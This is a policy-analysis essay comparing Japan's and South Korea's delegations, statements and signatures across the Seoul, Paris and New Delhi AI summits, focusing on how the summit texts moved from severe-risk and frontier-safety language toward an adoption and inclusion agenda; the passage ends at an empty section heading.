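# Japan and South Korea at the Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026 AI summits

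## What Japan and South Korea had agreed to by the end of the Seoul summit

Japan and South Korea have taken part in all four international AI summits since 2023, which bring governments together with AI companies and researchers. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, and France and India co-hosted the third in Paris in February 2025. India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs sets out this sequence in *AI Diplomacy*.

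The Bletchley meeting dealt mainly with the dangers of the most capable AI systems. Later summits gave more attention to an adoption and inclusion agenda, which meant spreading the use of AI, widening access to it and helping poorer countries build it. Japan and South Korea signed the Paris statement, which the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, and a year later all four endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Whether Japan and South Korea maintained the earlier focus on danger or moved to the newer agenda has to be judged against what they had agreed to before. By the end of the Seoul summit, both had endorsed some quite specific language about severe risks.

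### Frontier AI, Bletchley Park and Seoul

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier in 2023 falls behind it as better ones appear. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, uses the term in much this sense but also includes narrower systems with harmful capabilities. Frontier safety is the work of preventing severe harm from frontier AI. The declaration says such harm could arise if people misuse a model on purpose, or if developers lose control of one whose behaviour does not match human intent. It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed it, including Japan, South Korea, the United States and China.

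At the Bletchley summit, a number of countries and companies also agreed that governments should lead tests of new models before their release, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). South Korea agreed to co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France was to host the next in-person one, as the UK government announced in *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023).

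On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, President Yoon Suk Yeol and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, co-chaired an online session for leaders. The next day, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, co-chaired an in-person meeting of ministers in Seoul.

South Korea used the chair to widen the agenda. Yoon proposed safety, innovation and inclusiveness as the three values for AI, according to the regulatory news service MLex, in *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024). The Korean daily Maeil Business Newspaper, in *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit*, counted the agreement on innovation and inclusiveness as part of the summit's biggest achievement, because Bletchley had concentrated on safety. The turn toward adoption and inclusion was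 therefore already under way nine months before the Paris summit, and Yoon was promoting it alongside safety.

### The three Seoul outcomes

Japan and South Korea joined Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union in adopting the leaders' text, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), published on the UK government's website. On frontier AI, the leaders only recognised that developers carry a particular responsibility and took note of the safety commitments that companies had just made. The declaration does not mention weapons, loss of control or risk thresholds. In an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), also published on the UK government's website, the same signatories stated their ambition for an international network for the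 science of AI safety.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), dated 22 May, has the stronger language. Twenty-seven countries, again including Japan and South Korea, and the European Union adopted it. The ministers named two abilities that could make a model severely dangerous. It might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Cyberattacks, a special concern at Bletchley, are not in either passage on severe risks.

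The ministers also addressed risk thresholds, which are set in advance and mark the point beyond which a model's risk is too high unless its developer acts to reduce it. A threshold can be based on a capability, such as guiding an untrained person through making a pathogen, or on an estimate of the likelihood and scale of harm. The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the point at which risk becomes severe and to define the capabilities that could bring a model to that point. They hoped to have proposals ready for consideration before the summit in France.

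This was a real commitment but a soft one. The ministers wrote of plans, roles and ambitions, but they set no thresholds, assigned nobody to draft them, and did not say what a government would do if a model crossed one. They did set a date, so it is fair to judge Paris by whether governments brought proposals on thresholds.

The same statement has six numbered paragraphs on safety and seven on innovation and inclusivity. The ministers backed the use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance, easier access to AI resources for small firms and universities, and training with developing countries. A Japanese or Korean minister who spoke on those subjects in 2025 or 2026 was therefore keeping to the Seoul text, but would depart from it if they left out safety.

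Sixteen companies went further than governments by agreeing to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the French summit, with thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". It would assess its models against those thresholds, before and during training where appropriate, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds with input from outsiders it trusts.

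Two of the sixteen original signatories, Naver and Samsung Electronics, are Korean and none is Japanese, according to the list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes organisations that joined later, up to 7 February 2025. Nationality matters because the commitments give a role to a company's "home government", the government of the country where it is headquartered. That government may advise on thresholds and evaluate models, and the company should share with it, as appropriate, details too sensitive to publish. After the summit, South Korea therefore had two companies that were expected to give it some account of their frontier safety work, while Japan had none among the original signatories.

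South Korea also had responsibilities as co-host. It had worked with the United Kingdom to secure the companies' agreement, and it had steered both sessions. When the summit closed, Lee promised stronger cooperation among AI safety institutes and said South Korea would carry the results forward to France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. He also offered to share successful cases of low-power AI chips to help limit AI's energy use.

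Japan had less to organise than South Korea but also signed the declaration, its annex and the ministerial statement. In a video message to the leaders' session, Prime Minister Kishida Fumio supported the summit's aims and called for international governance to reduce the risks of AI (Kishida, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*). The only risk he named was disinformation. Most of the message was about the safety institute and the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had already set up.

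### AI safety institutes and the Hiroshima AI Process

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom launched the first at the time of the Bletchley summit so that the state could examine models itself for dangers ranging from bias to loss of control. The Seoul signatories described bodies that support research, carry out tests or write guidance, and a country may choose among these roles. Japan set up its institute in February 2024. *Japan's Latest Science and Technology Policies*, a set of slides by the science minister, Kiuchi Minoru (2025), lists the institute's early products as a guide to evaluating AI safety and another to red teaming, which means probing a system as an attacker would. In July 2025 the institute was still developing its capacity to carry out assessments itself. The network foreseen in Seoul started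 work in November 2024.

Japan's own contribution to AI governance, the Hiroshima AI Process, predates the summits. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, launched it in May 2023 under Japan's presidency to consider international rules for generative AI. By the end of that year the G7 had agreed voluntary guiding principles for everyone who builds or uses AI and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Participants at Bletchley expected the principles and the code to serve as a baseline for frontier developers. In May 2024, less than three weeks before the Seoul summit, Kishida launched the Friends Group, through which governments outside the G7 can support the process. Its 49 initial members, a mix of countries and regions, included South Korea and all the others represented at the Seoul leaders' session. To join, a government need only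 endorse the spirit of the process. Kishida called the Seoul and Hiroshima work complementary, and the leaders supported the code of conduct in their declaration. Japan could therefore address AI risk at any later summit by promoting the Hiroshima process, without taking up the thresholds agreed in Seoul.

### Four kinds of evidence

Governments rarely explain why they acted as they did at a summit. The evidence of their conduct is the rank of the delegation they sent, the wording of their statements, what they signed, and any proposals or resources they brought.

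A delegate's rank is a rough sign of how much a government cared about a meeting, because senior people have little time, though an election or a sitting of parliament can also keep a minister at home. Rank doesn't show what the government wanted from the meeting. For example, the agenda of the ministerial meeting at Bletchley included the risks of frontier AI, and Japan's delegate described a speech translation app (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation*, 2023), but a cabinet minister with the same brief would have done the same.

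Wording is a better guide to a government's own priorities. A speaker with only a few minutes has to choose what to mention, so Kishida's choice of disinformation over biological weapons suggests something about Japan's priorities. But the omission is limited evidence, because the next day Japan adopted the ministers' statement, which covered both such weapons and loss of control. Official summaries of speeches also leave things out, so a full text is better evidence than a ministry's summary.

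A signature shows what language a government will accept in public. It is poor evidence of enthusiasm, because negotiators write these texts so that many countries can accept them, and none of the Seoul texts sets a penalty for ignoring it. Signatures also don't show who attended. *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Australia joined the leaders' declaration without taking part in their session. China sent officials to Seoul but is not among the signatories of the ministers' statement. A signature is much more informative when other governments refuse to sign than when nearly all of them do.

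Proposals and resources deserve the most weight. Founding an institute, hosting a summit or paying for a programme takes money or political effort, so a government that does so for frontier safety has shown more commitment than one that only praises it. However, it may take years to check whether a government has delivered what it announced. A proposal may also serve the country that makes it. Lee's offer on low-power chips addressed a real worry about energy, but it also suited South Korea, which has a large chip industry.

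### Japanese and Korean ranks

The head of government is the prime minister in Japan and the president in South Korea, where the prime minister ranks below the president. A message from Japan's prime minister is therefore comparable to one from South Korea's president.

The political posts in a Japanese ministry, from highest to lowest, are minister, state minister and parliamentary vice-minister. A parliamentary vice-minister is a junior politician two steps below the minister, although the English title suggests a higher rank. Japan also has special advisors to the prime minister, who work for the prime minister directly and do not head a ministry. They may have influence with the prime minister, but theirs is not a cabinet post.

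Japan had set a modest standard for attendance before Paris by sending a parliamentary vice-minister to each summit, Komori to Bletchley and Nishida Shoji to Seoul. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reported in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) that Nishida attended the ministers' session in Seoul and presented Japan's safety institute there. Kishida joined the Bletchley summit online and sent a recording to the Seoul summit. Sending another parliamentary vice-minister to a later summit would therefore match Japan's earlier attendance, while sending a minister would raise its level.

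The Seoul summit is a bad baseline for judging the seniority of South Korea's later delegations, since a host naturally fields its president and its minister. A better comparison is between delegations led by the minister of science and ICT (information and communication technology), who co-chaired in Seoul. In the autumn of 2025 the government raised that ministry to deputy prime minister level, one of only two with that standing, according to MLex, in *South Korea's science ministry upgraded to lead government AI policy* (2025). The science minister now also holds the title of deputy prime minister. The change brought authority to direct other ministries on AI policy, but it was a domestic change unrelated to any summit. A delegation led by the minister after the change would look more senior than one led by the minister before it, even if South Korea had not decided to send anyone higher.

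## What the Paris statement said and why the United States and United Kingdom refused it

More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part in the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, whereas Britain had capped the Bletchley summit at 100 people. These figures come from *France's AI Action Summit*, which Laura Caroli wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. She says the size of the gathering made consensus much harder.

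On the second day, the French president's office issued the AI Action Summit's outcome text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Only the fifth of its six numbered paragraphs is mainly about safety.

### The six paragraphs

The statement's first paragraph sets out the aims of serving the public interest and narrowing digital divides, or gaps in access to technology. It also gives three principles: science, solutions based on open AI models, and policy standards. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, as at earlier summits.

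In the second paragraph of the statement, the signatories favour an approach that would make AI "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" and respectful of human rights. They say it is urgent to reduce inequalities and help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

The third paragraph is the longest. It acknowledges existing international work, including Japan's Hiroshima AI Process, and then lists six priorities. These are wider access to AI, AI that is open and safe, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, sustainability, and international cooperation. Three practical measures follow:

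- **Public-interest AI.** A group of founding members launched a platform and incubator to support shared data, computing power, training and technical help. The British trade association techUK identifies the platform as Current AI in techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* and reports that it began with $400 million from the French government, philanthropies and companies including Google.
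- **Energy.** The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency.
- **Jobs.** They recognised the need for a network of observatories to study how AI affects work.

A footnote to the Élysée's text lists the nine founders of the public-interest platform, not the statement's signatories: Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India. Japan and South Korea are not among them. Signing the statement did not oblige a country to join the platform. An annex to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that Italy signed but reserved the right to decide later whether to join, because it had too few details.

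The fourth paragraph, on governance, calls for a "global reflection" in which safety is one topic alongside sustainable development, innovation, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. The signatories also reaffirmed plans for a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both from the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement.

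In the first sentence of the fifth paragraph, the signatories state that the benefits of AI depend on progress in "Trust and Safety". In the second, they commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in international cooperation on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". In the third and last, they make the paragraph's only promises, which are to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity, such as disinformation, and to continue work on transparency.

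The statement's sixth paragraph lists four upcoming events, including a summit in Kigali and the 2025 World AI Conference. They do not include the next meeting in the summit series, although the French presidency announced that India would host it.

### What remained of the Seoul language

The Paris statement omits most of what Japan and South Korea had accepted in Seoul on severe risks. It does not contain the words "frontier", "threshold" or "weapons", or mention AI safety institutes. The table compares it with the statement that ministers adopted at the AI Seoul Summit.

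| Subject | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | A severe risk if a model gives non-state actors meaningful help | Absent |
| Models that evade human oversight | A severe risk | Absent |
| Risk thresholds | A plan to identify them, with proposals before the French summit | Absent |
| Outside evaluation of frontier models | A growing role for governments in promoting it | Absent |
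| AI safety institutes | Plans to share test data and work on testing guidelines | Absent |
| Information integrity | Absent | A promise to keep addressing the risks |
| Energy | Encouragement to use efficient models and low-power chips | An international observatory |
| Jobs | Training for workers | A network of observatories |
| Developing countries | Joint research and training | Help to build AI capacity, and the public-interest platform |
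| Market concentration | Absent | An aim to avoid it |

The limit to civil uses doesn't explain the omissions, because a terrorist who asks a commercial chatbot for help with a pathogen is misusing a civil product. The Seoul ministers had covered that case.

The statement contains no proposals on thresholds, so governments missed their own deadline, at least in their joint text. Companies did more. According to CSIS, many of those that had made safety commitments in Seoul complied with them, but none presented its safety framework at the Paris event, where they talked about innovation and new products instead.

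The signatories of the Paris statement did no more than "note" the companies' commitments, as the Seoul leaders had in their declaration. But the statement was weaker than the declaration on the Hiroshima process. The Seoul leaders had undertaken to support putting the process's code of conduct into practice, while the Paris statement only listed the process among other initiatives.

The Paris summit added institutions and money for subjects the Seoul ministers had already covered, such as energy and skills, but its statement dropped their passages on severe risk.

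The text was nearly final well before the American vice president, JD Vance, spoke on 11 February, so it would be wrong to blame him for the disappearance. *Leaked*, from the AI news publication Transformer, printed a draft dated 30 January whose paragraph on safety is the same as in the final version. A copy dated 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has that paragraph too. It differs from the final version in one sentence of the fourth paragraph, on mapping existing areas of AI governance, where the final text merely takes note of discussions in other forums. EU member states had voted unanimously on the evening of 6 February to let the European Commission endorse the statement.

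The organisers may have softened even earlier drafts to suit the new American administration, but the French hosts also had their own views on AI risk. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit's preparation, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

### Who signed

Japan and South Korea are both on the Élysée's list of signatories. The first English release lists 58 countries, but Estonia appears twice and Cambodia is missing, so it names only 57. It also lists 15 organisations, including the United Nations and the AI company Hugging Face. The French version, the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), has a corrected list of 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The AI Action Summit (2025) text on the Canadian prime minister's website has the same 60 names.

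These two versions explain most of the reported figures. A count of 58 covers only countries, and 60 includes the two regional bodies, though the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* describes all 60 as countries.

The figure of 61 probably reflects late signatures. Reuters reported that the Élysée said more countries could still sign, and on 13 February the events organiser Climate Action counted 61 countries plus the two regional bodies, for a total of 63 signatories. CSIS also gives 61 but includes regional blocs in that number, which does not match either count. Japan and South Korea were on the list from the first day, so these differences do not affect them.

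Nine of the eleven parties to the Seoul leaders' declaration signed the Paris statement, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Japan and South Korea signed, as did most of their usual partners. China also signed. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had joined the Seoul ministers' statement but are missing from the Élysée's list, which does not prove that they refused to sign.

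### Why the United States refused

The American government gave no immediate reason for refusing, and the Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors, reported that it had declined to give one. The best evidence of its reasons is therefore Vance's speech, although he did not mention the statement in it.

Vance (2025), in *Remarks*, told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. His four main points were that American AI would remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and the technology should create jobs for American workers. He argued that large companies often ask for safety rules because they keep out competitors. He also criticised two European Union laws, on online content and data protection, and warned against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. He said the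 future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Near the end, Vance (2025), in *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, acknowledged that safety concerns would not vanish altogether, but he wanted the focus on opportunity.

Vance's speech explains only part of the refusal, because the statement regulates nothing. He and the signatories agreed on some points, including that AI should benefit workers and that a few large firms should not control the market. The disagreement was probably over other parts of the text. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

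*The Paris Summit*, from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, gives a similar list of American objections: existential risk, the environment and a role for the United Nations. The final text includes the environment and the UN, but neither it nor the drafts of 30 January and 7 February mention existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity. If American officials did raise that objection, they must have been responding to an earlier draft or to something outside the statement.

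### Why the United Kingdom refused

A British government spokesperson explained the refusal by saying that the government agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on "harder questions around national security". On the day of the refusal, Downing Street also described the matter as one of "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

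In July 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked about the refusal, and Twycross (2025), a government minister, repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word in a letter. She pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Britain evidently did not object to the summit as a whole or to environmental aims.

Many observers suspected that Britain was simply following the United States. The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reported that Downing Street denied this and that a spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, was "not aware of the US reasons or position". In *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI nevertheless attributed the decision to strategic alignment with Washington and a British preference for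 lighter regulation than the EU's. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, told the BBC that it welcomed the refusal, partly because the decision preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to tell what the government disagreed with in the text.

Birtwistle's difficulty is understandable, since Britain objected mostly to what the statement left out. The text does omit weapons, cyberattacks and national security. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name fits Britain's stated reason for refusing, but it would fit a wish to sound more like the Trump administration equally well, and both motives may have been at work. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the institute, had linked the two before the summit, telling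 Transformer that the draft contained nothing concrete on government testing of AI systems and that Britain should strongly consider refusing it if the Americans did.

### How researchers judged the summit

Few published assessments disputed that official attention had moved away from safety. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, in *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), called the focus on competition and growth a significant change in AI policymaking. The European Policy Centre found no substantial safety commitments in the declaration, even though scientists had just published the first full International AI Safety Report.

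Caroli, writing for CSIS, found that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents and that leaders played it down in their speeches. But around 100 side events accompanied the summit, and some dealt with frontier AI and loss of human control. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who coordinated the safety report, spoke at many of them. Discussion of safety had moved from the main summit to these events, where researchers, companies and safety institutes continued to work on it.

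In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the British defence think tank RUSI gave a less favourable account of those margins, saying that participating organisations had to hastily arrange talks on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. RUSI also found that discussion of AI's present harms was muted. If so, the organisers had not simply shifted attention from speculative dangers to current ones.

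Unlike the safety researchers, Tasioulas and his Oxford colleagues welcomed the move away from existential threats and towards sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and the future of work. They too called the summit a missed opportunity, but because the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach to regulation. A reader who shares their view could count the Paris signatures in Japan's and South Korea's favour, though not as a commitment to frontier safety.

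### What a signature at Paris can prove

Given the British refusal, there is only weak reason to infer that Japan and South Korea signed because they cared about safety. The evidence for that inference is that the signatories promised safe and trustworthy AI, and that the United States, the most prominent government to refuse, had just belittled concern about safety.

Whether a government signed the statement does not measure its concern about frontier risk. If Britain's stated reasons were sincere, it refused because the text did too little on security, a gap the signatories were willing to accept. If Britain was instead following Washington, it refused because of its relations with the United States, and another government's signature might mean only that it felt less need to follow Washington.

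The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it considered the text vague and unambitious, CSIS reports. Its head, Max Tegmark, had complained before the plenary session that the leaked draft omitted these risks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World leaders seek elusive AI common ground at Paris summit*.

A government that disliked the thin paragraph on safety could still reasonably sign the statement to keep countries talking and preserve some mention of Bletchley and Seoul. Australia presented its signature this way. Its Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the statement as building on the two earlier declarations, and pointed to a working track in Paris on the safety institutes, the scientific report and the company commitments. By signing, China also commended the Seoul summit's work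 on safety, although it had not joined the Seoul ministers' text. Hersey (2025) concluded in the MLex article *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* that the summit series was keeping the global conversation going, although its focus had shifted to national competition.

On this argument, a country could sign and still be concerned about safety, but its signature isn't evidence of that concern. Commending a past summit commits nobody to continue its work on thresholds or testing. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign in Paris and still endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, so a signature wasn't necessary to stay in the process. The future of the series was in some doubt even among supporters of multilateral work. European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits and concentrating on existing international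 bodies.

Japan and South Korea each had reasons to sign that had little to do with frontier risk. The statement acknowledged Japan's Hiroshima process and promised action on information integrity, which covers the one danger Kishida had named in his message to the Seoul summit. If South Korea had refused, it would have rejected a statement that praised a summit it had just hosted, though Britain refused despite being in the same position.

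By signing, Japan and South Korea publicly accepted the adoption and inclusion agenda and showed they were willing to do so without the United States, a close ally of both. That willingness has some significance because Transformer had reported doubts the week before that the United States would sign. But neither government took much diplomatic risk, since Canada, Australia, Singapore and the whole European Union also signed.

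## Whom Japan and South Korea sent to Paris and what they said there

Japan's and South Korea's choice of delegates and topics in Paris is a better guide to what each government wanted from the summit than its signature. South Korea sent its science minister, who spoke about electricity and computer chips. Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister, and two weeks later held its own AI meeting in Tokyo, where more senior politicians took part.

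### Japan's delegate

Matsumoto Hisashi, a parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs, attended the summit for Japan. The foreign ministry's *Press Releases Archive February 2025* (2025) lists a release on his attendance under 12 February and another, on the results of his visit to France, under 14 February. The visit also appears in the ministry's chronology *Japan-France Relations* (2025). These entries document his attendance, but not which meetings he joined or what he said.

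Matsumoto, who came from the Foreign Ministry, had the same rank as Komori and Nishida, Japan's delegates at Bletchley and Seoul. Those two came from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which handles much of Japan's AI policy. The government may have chosen Matsumoto because it saw Paris as more of a diplomatic occasion than a technical one, or because Matsumoto was free to travel.

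Several other governments sent far more senior people. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the summit, Vance led the American delegation, and Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, spoke on stage. Less than a week later, Japan's Foreign Ministry sent Miyaji, a state minister and so one rank above Matsumoto, to address the Indian Ocean Conference. But parliamentary vice-ministers often represent Japan at large multilateral meetings. Another, Ikuina Akiko, took part in a high-level session of the United Nations Human Rights Council later in February. Matsumoto's rank suggests that Japan treated Paris as a routine multilateral meeting.

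### Japanese experts in Paris

The Japan AI Safety Institute also took part in the summit, which it lists among its major international meetings in a slide presentation (2025). The presentation gives the dates as 6 to 11 February, which include the days of events before the leaders arrived. The network of safety institutes held its second meeting in Paris that month, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).

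The network used the occasion to publish a joint test of AI models in different languages. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Japanese or Korean, and the testers wanted better ways to find such failures. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, according to *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) confirms that South Korea also took part. Kim Myuhng-joo, the director of South Korea's institute, had said in January that the findings should come out in Paris, Choonsik Yoo of MLex reported in *Google, Mistral AI models tested for language, cultural risks* (2025).

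Slides from South Korea's AI Safety Institute describe the test in more detail. The testers examined Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. They used four sets of test questions, two of them on cyberattacks (CyberSecEval and Cybench). They found that grading the answers was partly subjective, translations were imperfect and automatic grading had limits.

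This was useful safety work, and cyberattacks had been a special concern at Bletchley. But neither model was among the most capable available in February 2025, and the main findings were about how to test models rather than how dangerous they were. Japan also left at least some of the publicity to Singapore, whose digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced a joint testing report with Japan at the summit, according to *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2025).

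Another Japanese group discussed risks closer to those in the Seoul ministers' statement. On 11 February the Tokyo expert centre of the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative that had recently joined forces with the OECD, took part in an official side event. The centre presented an AI safety project, part of which concerned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. That part had produced a database of ways to address AI risks, drawn from more than 500 organisations. The centre also held a session on agentic AI, or systems that pursue goals with little supervision. Experts discussed whether such systems might set their own goals and how people could keep control of them, according to *SAFE Project Outcomes* (2025) from NICT, a Japanese state research institute for communications technology.

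A Japanese centre put loss of control on the programme in Paris. The speakers who discussed it were researchers, and their session did not commit the Japanese government to anything.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's definition of AI safety was broader and less alarming than the Seoul ministers' account of severe risk. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025), dated five days before the summit opened, defines AI safety to include fairness, privacy, transparency, protection against outside attack, and the reduction of physical, psychological and economic risks to society. A biological attack would count as a physical risk, but the definition doesn't single out weapons or loss of human control. The institute also observed that the United States had expanded the scope of AI safety to include national security, which implies that it saw national security as an American addition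 rather than part of the core subject.

### The Friends Group meeting in Tokyo

On 27 and 28 February, Japan hosted the first face-to-face meeting of the Friends Group, the governments that support the Hiroshima AI Process. The group had grown from 49 countries and regions to 55. About 40 of them sent representatives to a Tokyo hotel, according to *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025), a short presentation on international developments in AI by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Most of the visitors were officials at the level of director-general, who run a bureau within a ministry.

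The hosts were more senior. Prime Minister Ishiba Shigeru opened the meeting with a video message, and Taira, the digital minister, sent another. Kiuchi, the science and technology policy minister, and Adachi, a state minister, gave speeches in person on the first day, and Ikuina closed the meeting on the second. *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, sets out this programme, which also included visits to the electronics company NEC and to NICT.

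The ranks of Japan's speakers exaggerate how much more political weight it gave its own forum than the Paris summit. Japan hosted the forum, and a minister can speak at a Tokyo hotel without missing a day of the Diet, Japan's parliament. The Diet was in session in February, and Ishiba's minority government could hardly spare ministers. Video messages are a fairer comparison because they require no travel. Kishida had sent one to Seoul, and Ishiba recorded one for the Friends Group but does not appear to have sent one to Paris.

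The reporting framework that Japan and its partners launched with the OECD earlier that month is stronger evidence of Japan's preference. Companies use it to disclose how they apply the Hiroshima process's code of conduct. Under the code, developers of advanced AI should look for dangers such as help with biological weapons, so the reports can contain information about frontier safety. However, participation is voluntary, and the framework does not set thresholds beyond which a company must stop.

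In Tokyo, Japan added a Partners' Community, a group of companies and other organisations that support the Friends Group and encourage developers to report. Its 16 founding members included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk. None was a Korean company. Members take on no financial or other obligations, so joining is weak evidence of what they will do.

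In *Video Message by Prime Minister ISHIBA*, Ishiba (2025) named "information manipulation and unintended transfers of sensitive data" as risks of AI. Kishida had named only disinformation in his message to Seoul. Neither prime minister mentioned weapons or loss of control, although Japan had signed texts that covered both. Ishiba also promised a law to promote innovation and address risks, and said he wanted Japan to be the friendliest country in the world for developing and using AI.

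The meeting also served the adoption and inclusion agenda. The communications ministry wanted to strengthen ties with developing countries and train their officials in AI policy. Ikuina promised to help those countries with AI governance and the conditions for using AI, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs IKUINA Akiko attended the closing ceremony* (2025). She said the Hiroshima process was moving from making rules to carrying them out. Japan followed up with a second meeting in March 2026, where it announced an action plan, according to the foreign ministry's *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs SHIMADA’s attendance at the closing ceremony* (2026).

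### South Korea's delegation

Yoo Sang-im, the minister of science and ICT, led the South Korean delegation to Paris. Lee had held the same post when he co-chaired the ministers' meeting in Seoul, so South Korea was again represented by a minister. The government later raised the ministry to deputy prime minister level.

South Korea could not send its elected president, Yoon, because the National Assembly had impeached him on 14 December 2024, eleven days after he declared martial law. The finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, was acting president during the Paris summit and had a political crisis to manage. Yoo was about as senior a delegate as South Korea could easily spare, so the absence of a president does not suggest that the government had lost interest in the summits.

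Days before the summit, The Korea Times' *Samsung, Naver executives to attend AI Action Summit in Paris next week* reported that others planning to go included Ko Hak-soo, chair of the Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's privacy regulator; Choi Soo-yeon, chief executive of Naver; and Cheun Kyung-whoon, chief technical officer of Samsung Electronics. The organisers had also invited Bae Kyung-hoon, president of LG AI Research.

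The Korea Times reported that the purpose of Cheun's trip was to assess trends in the AI and technology industries. It expected DeepSeek, a recent Chinese model that had surprised the industry, to be a main topic of the summit. Naver and Samsung had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before this summit, so their executives could also have used it to explain how they would decide whether a model was too dangerous.

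In Paris, Ko's commission joined the data protection authorities of Australia, France, Ireland and the United Kingdom in a declaration on data governance for AI that protects privacy. The declaration was consistent with the Paris statement's language on human rights and trustworthy AI, but it had little to do with frontier safety, which is outside a privacy regulator's main job.

### Electricity, chips and bilateral meetings

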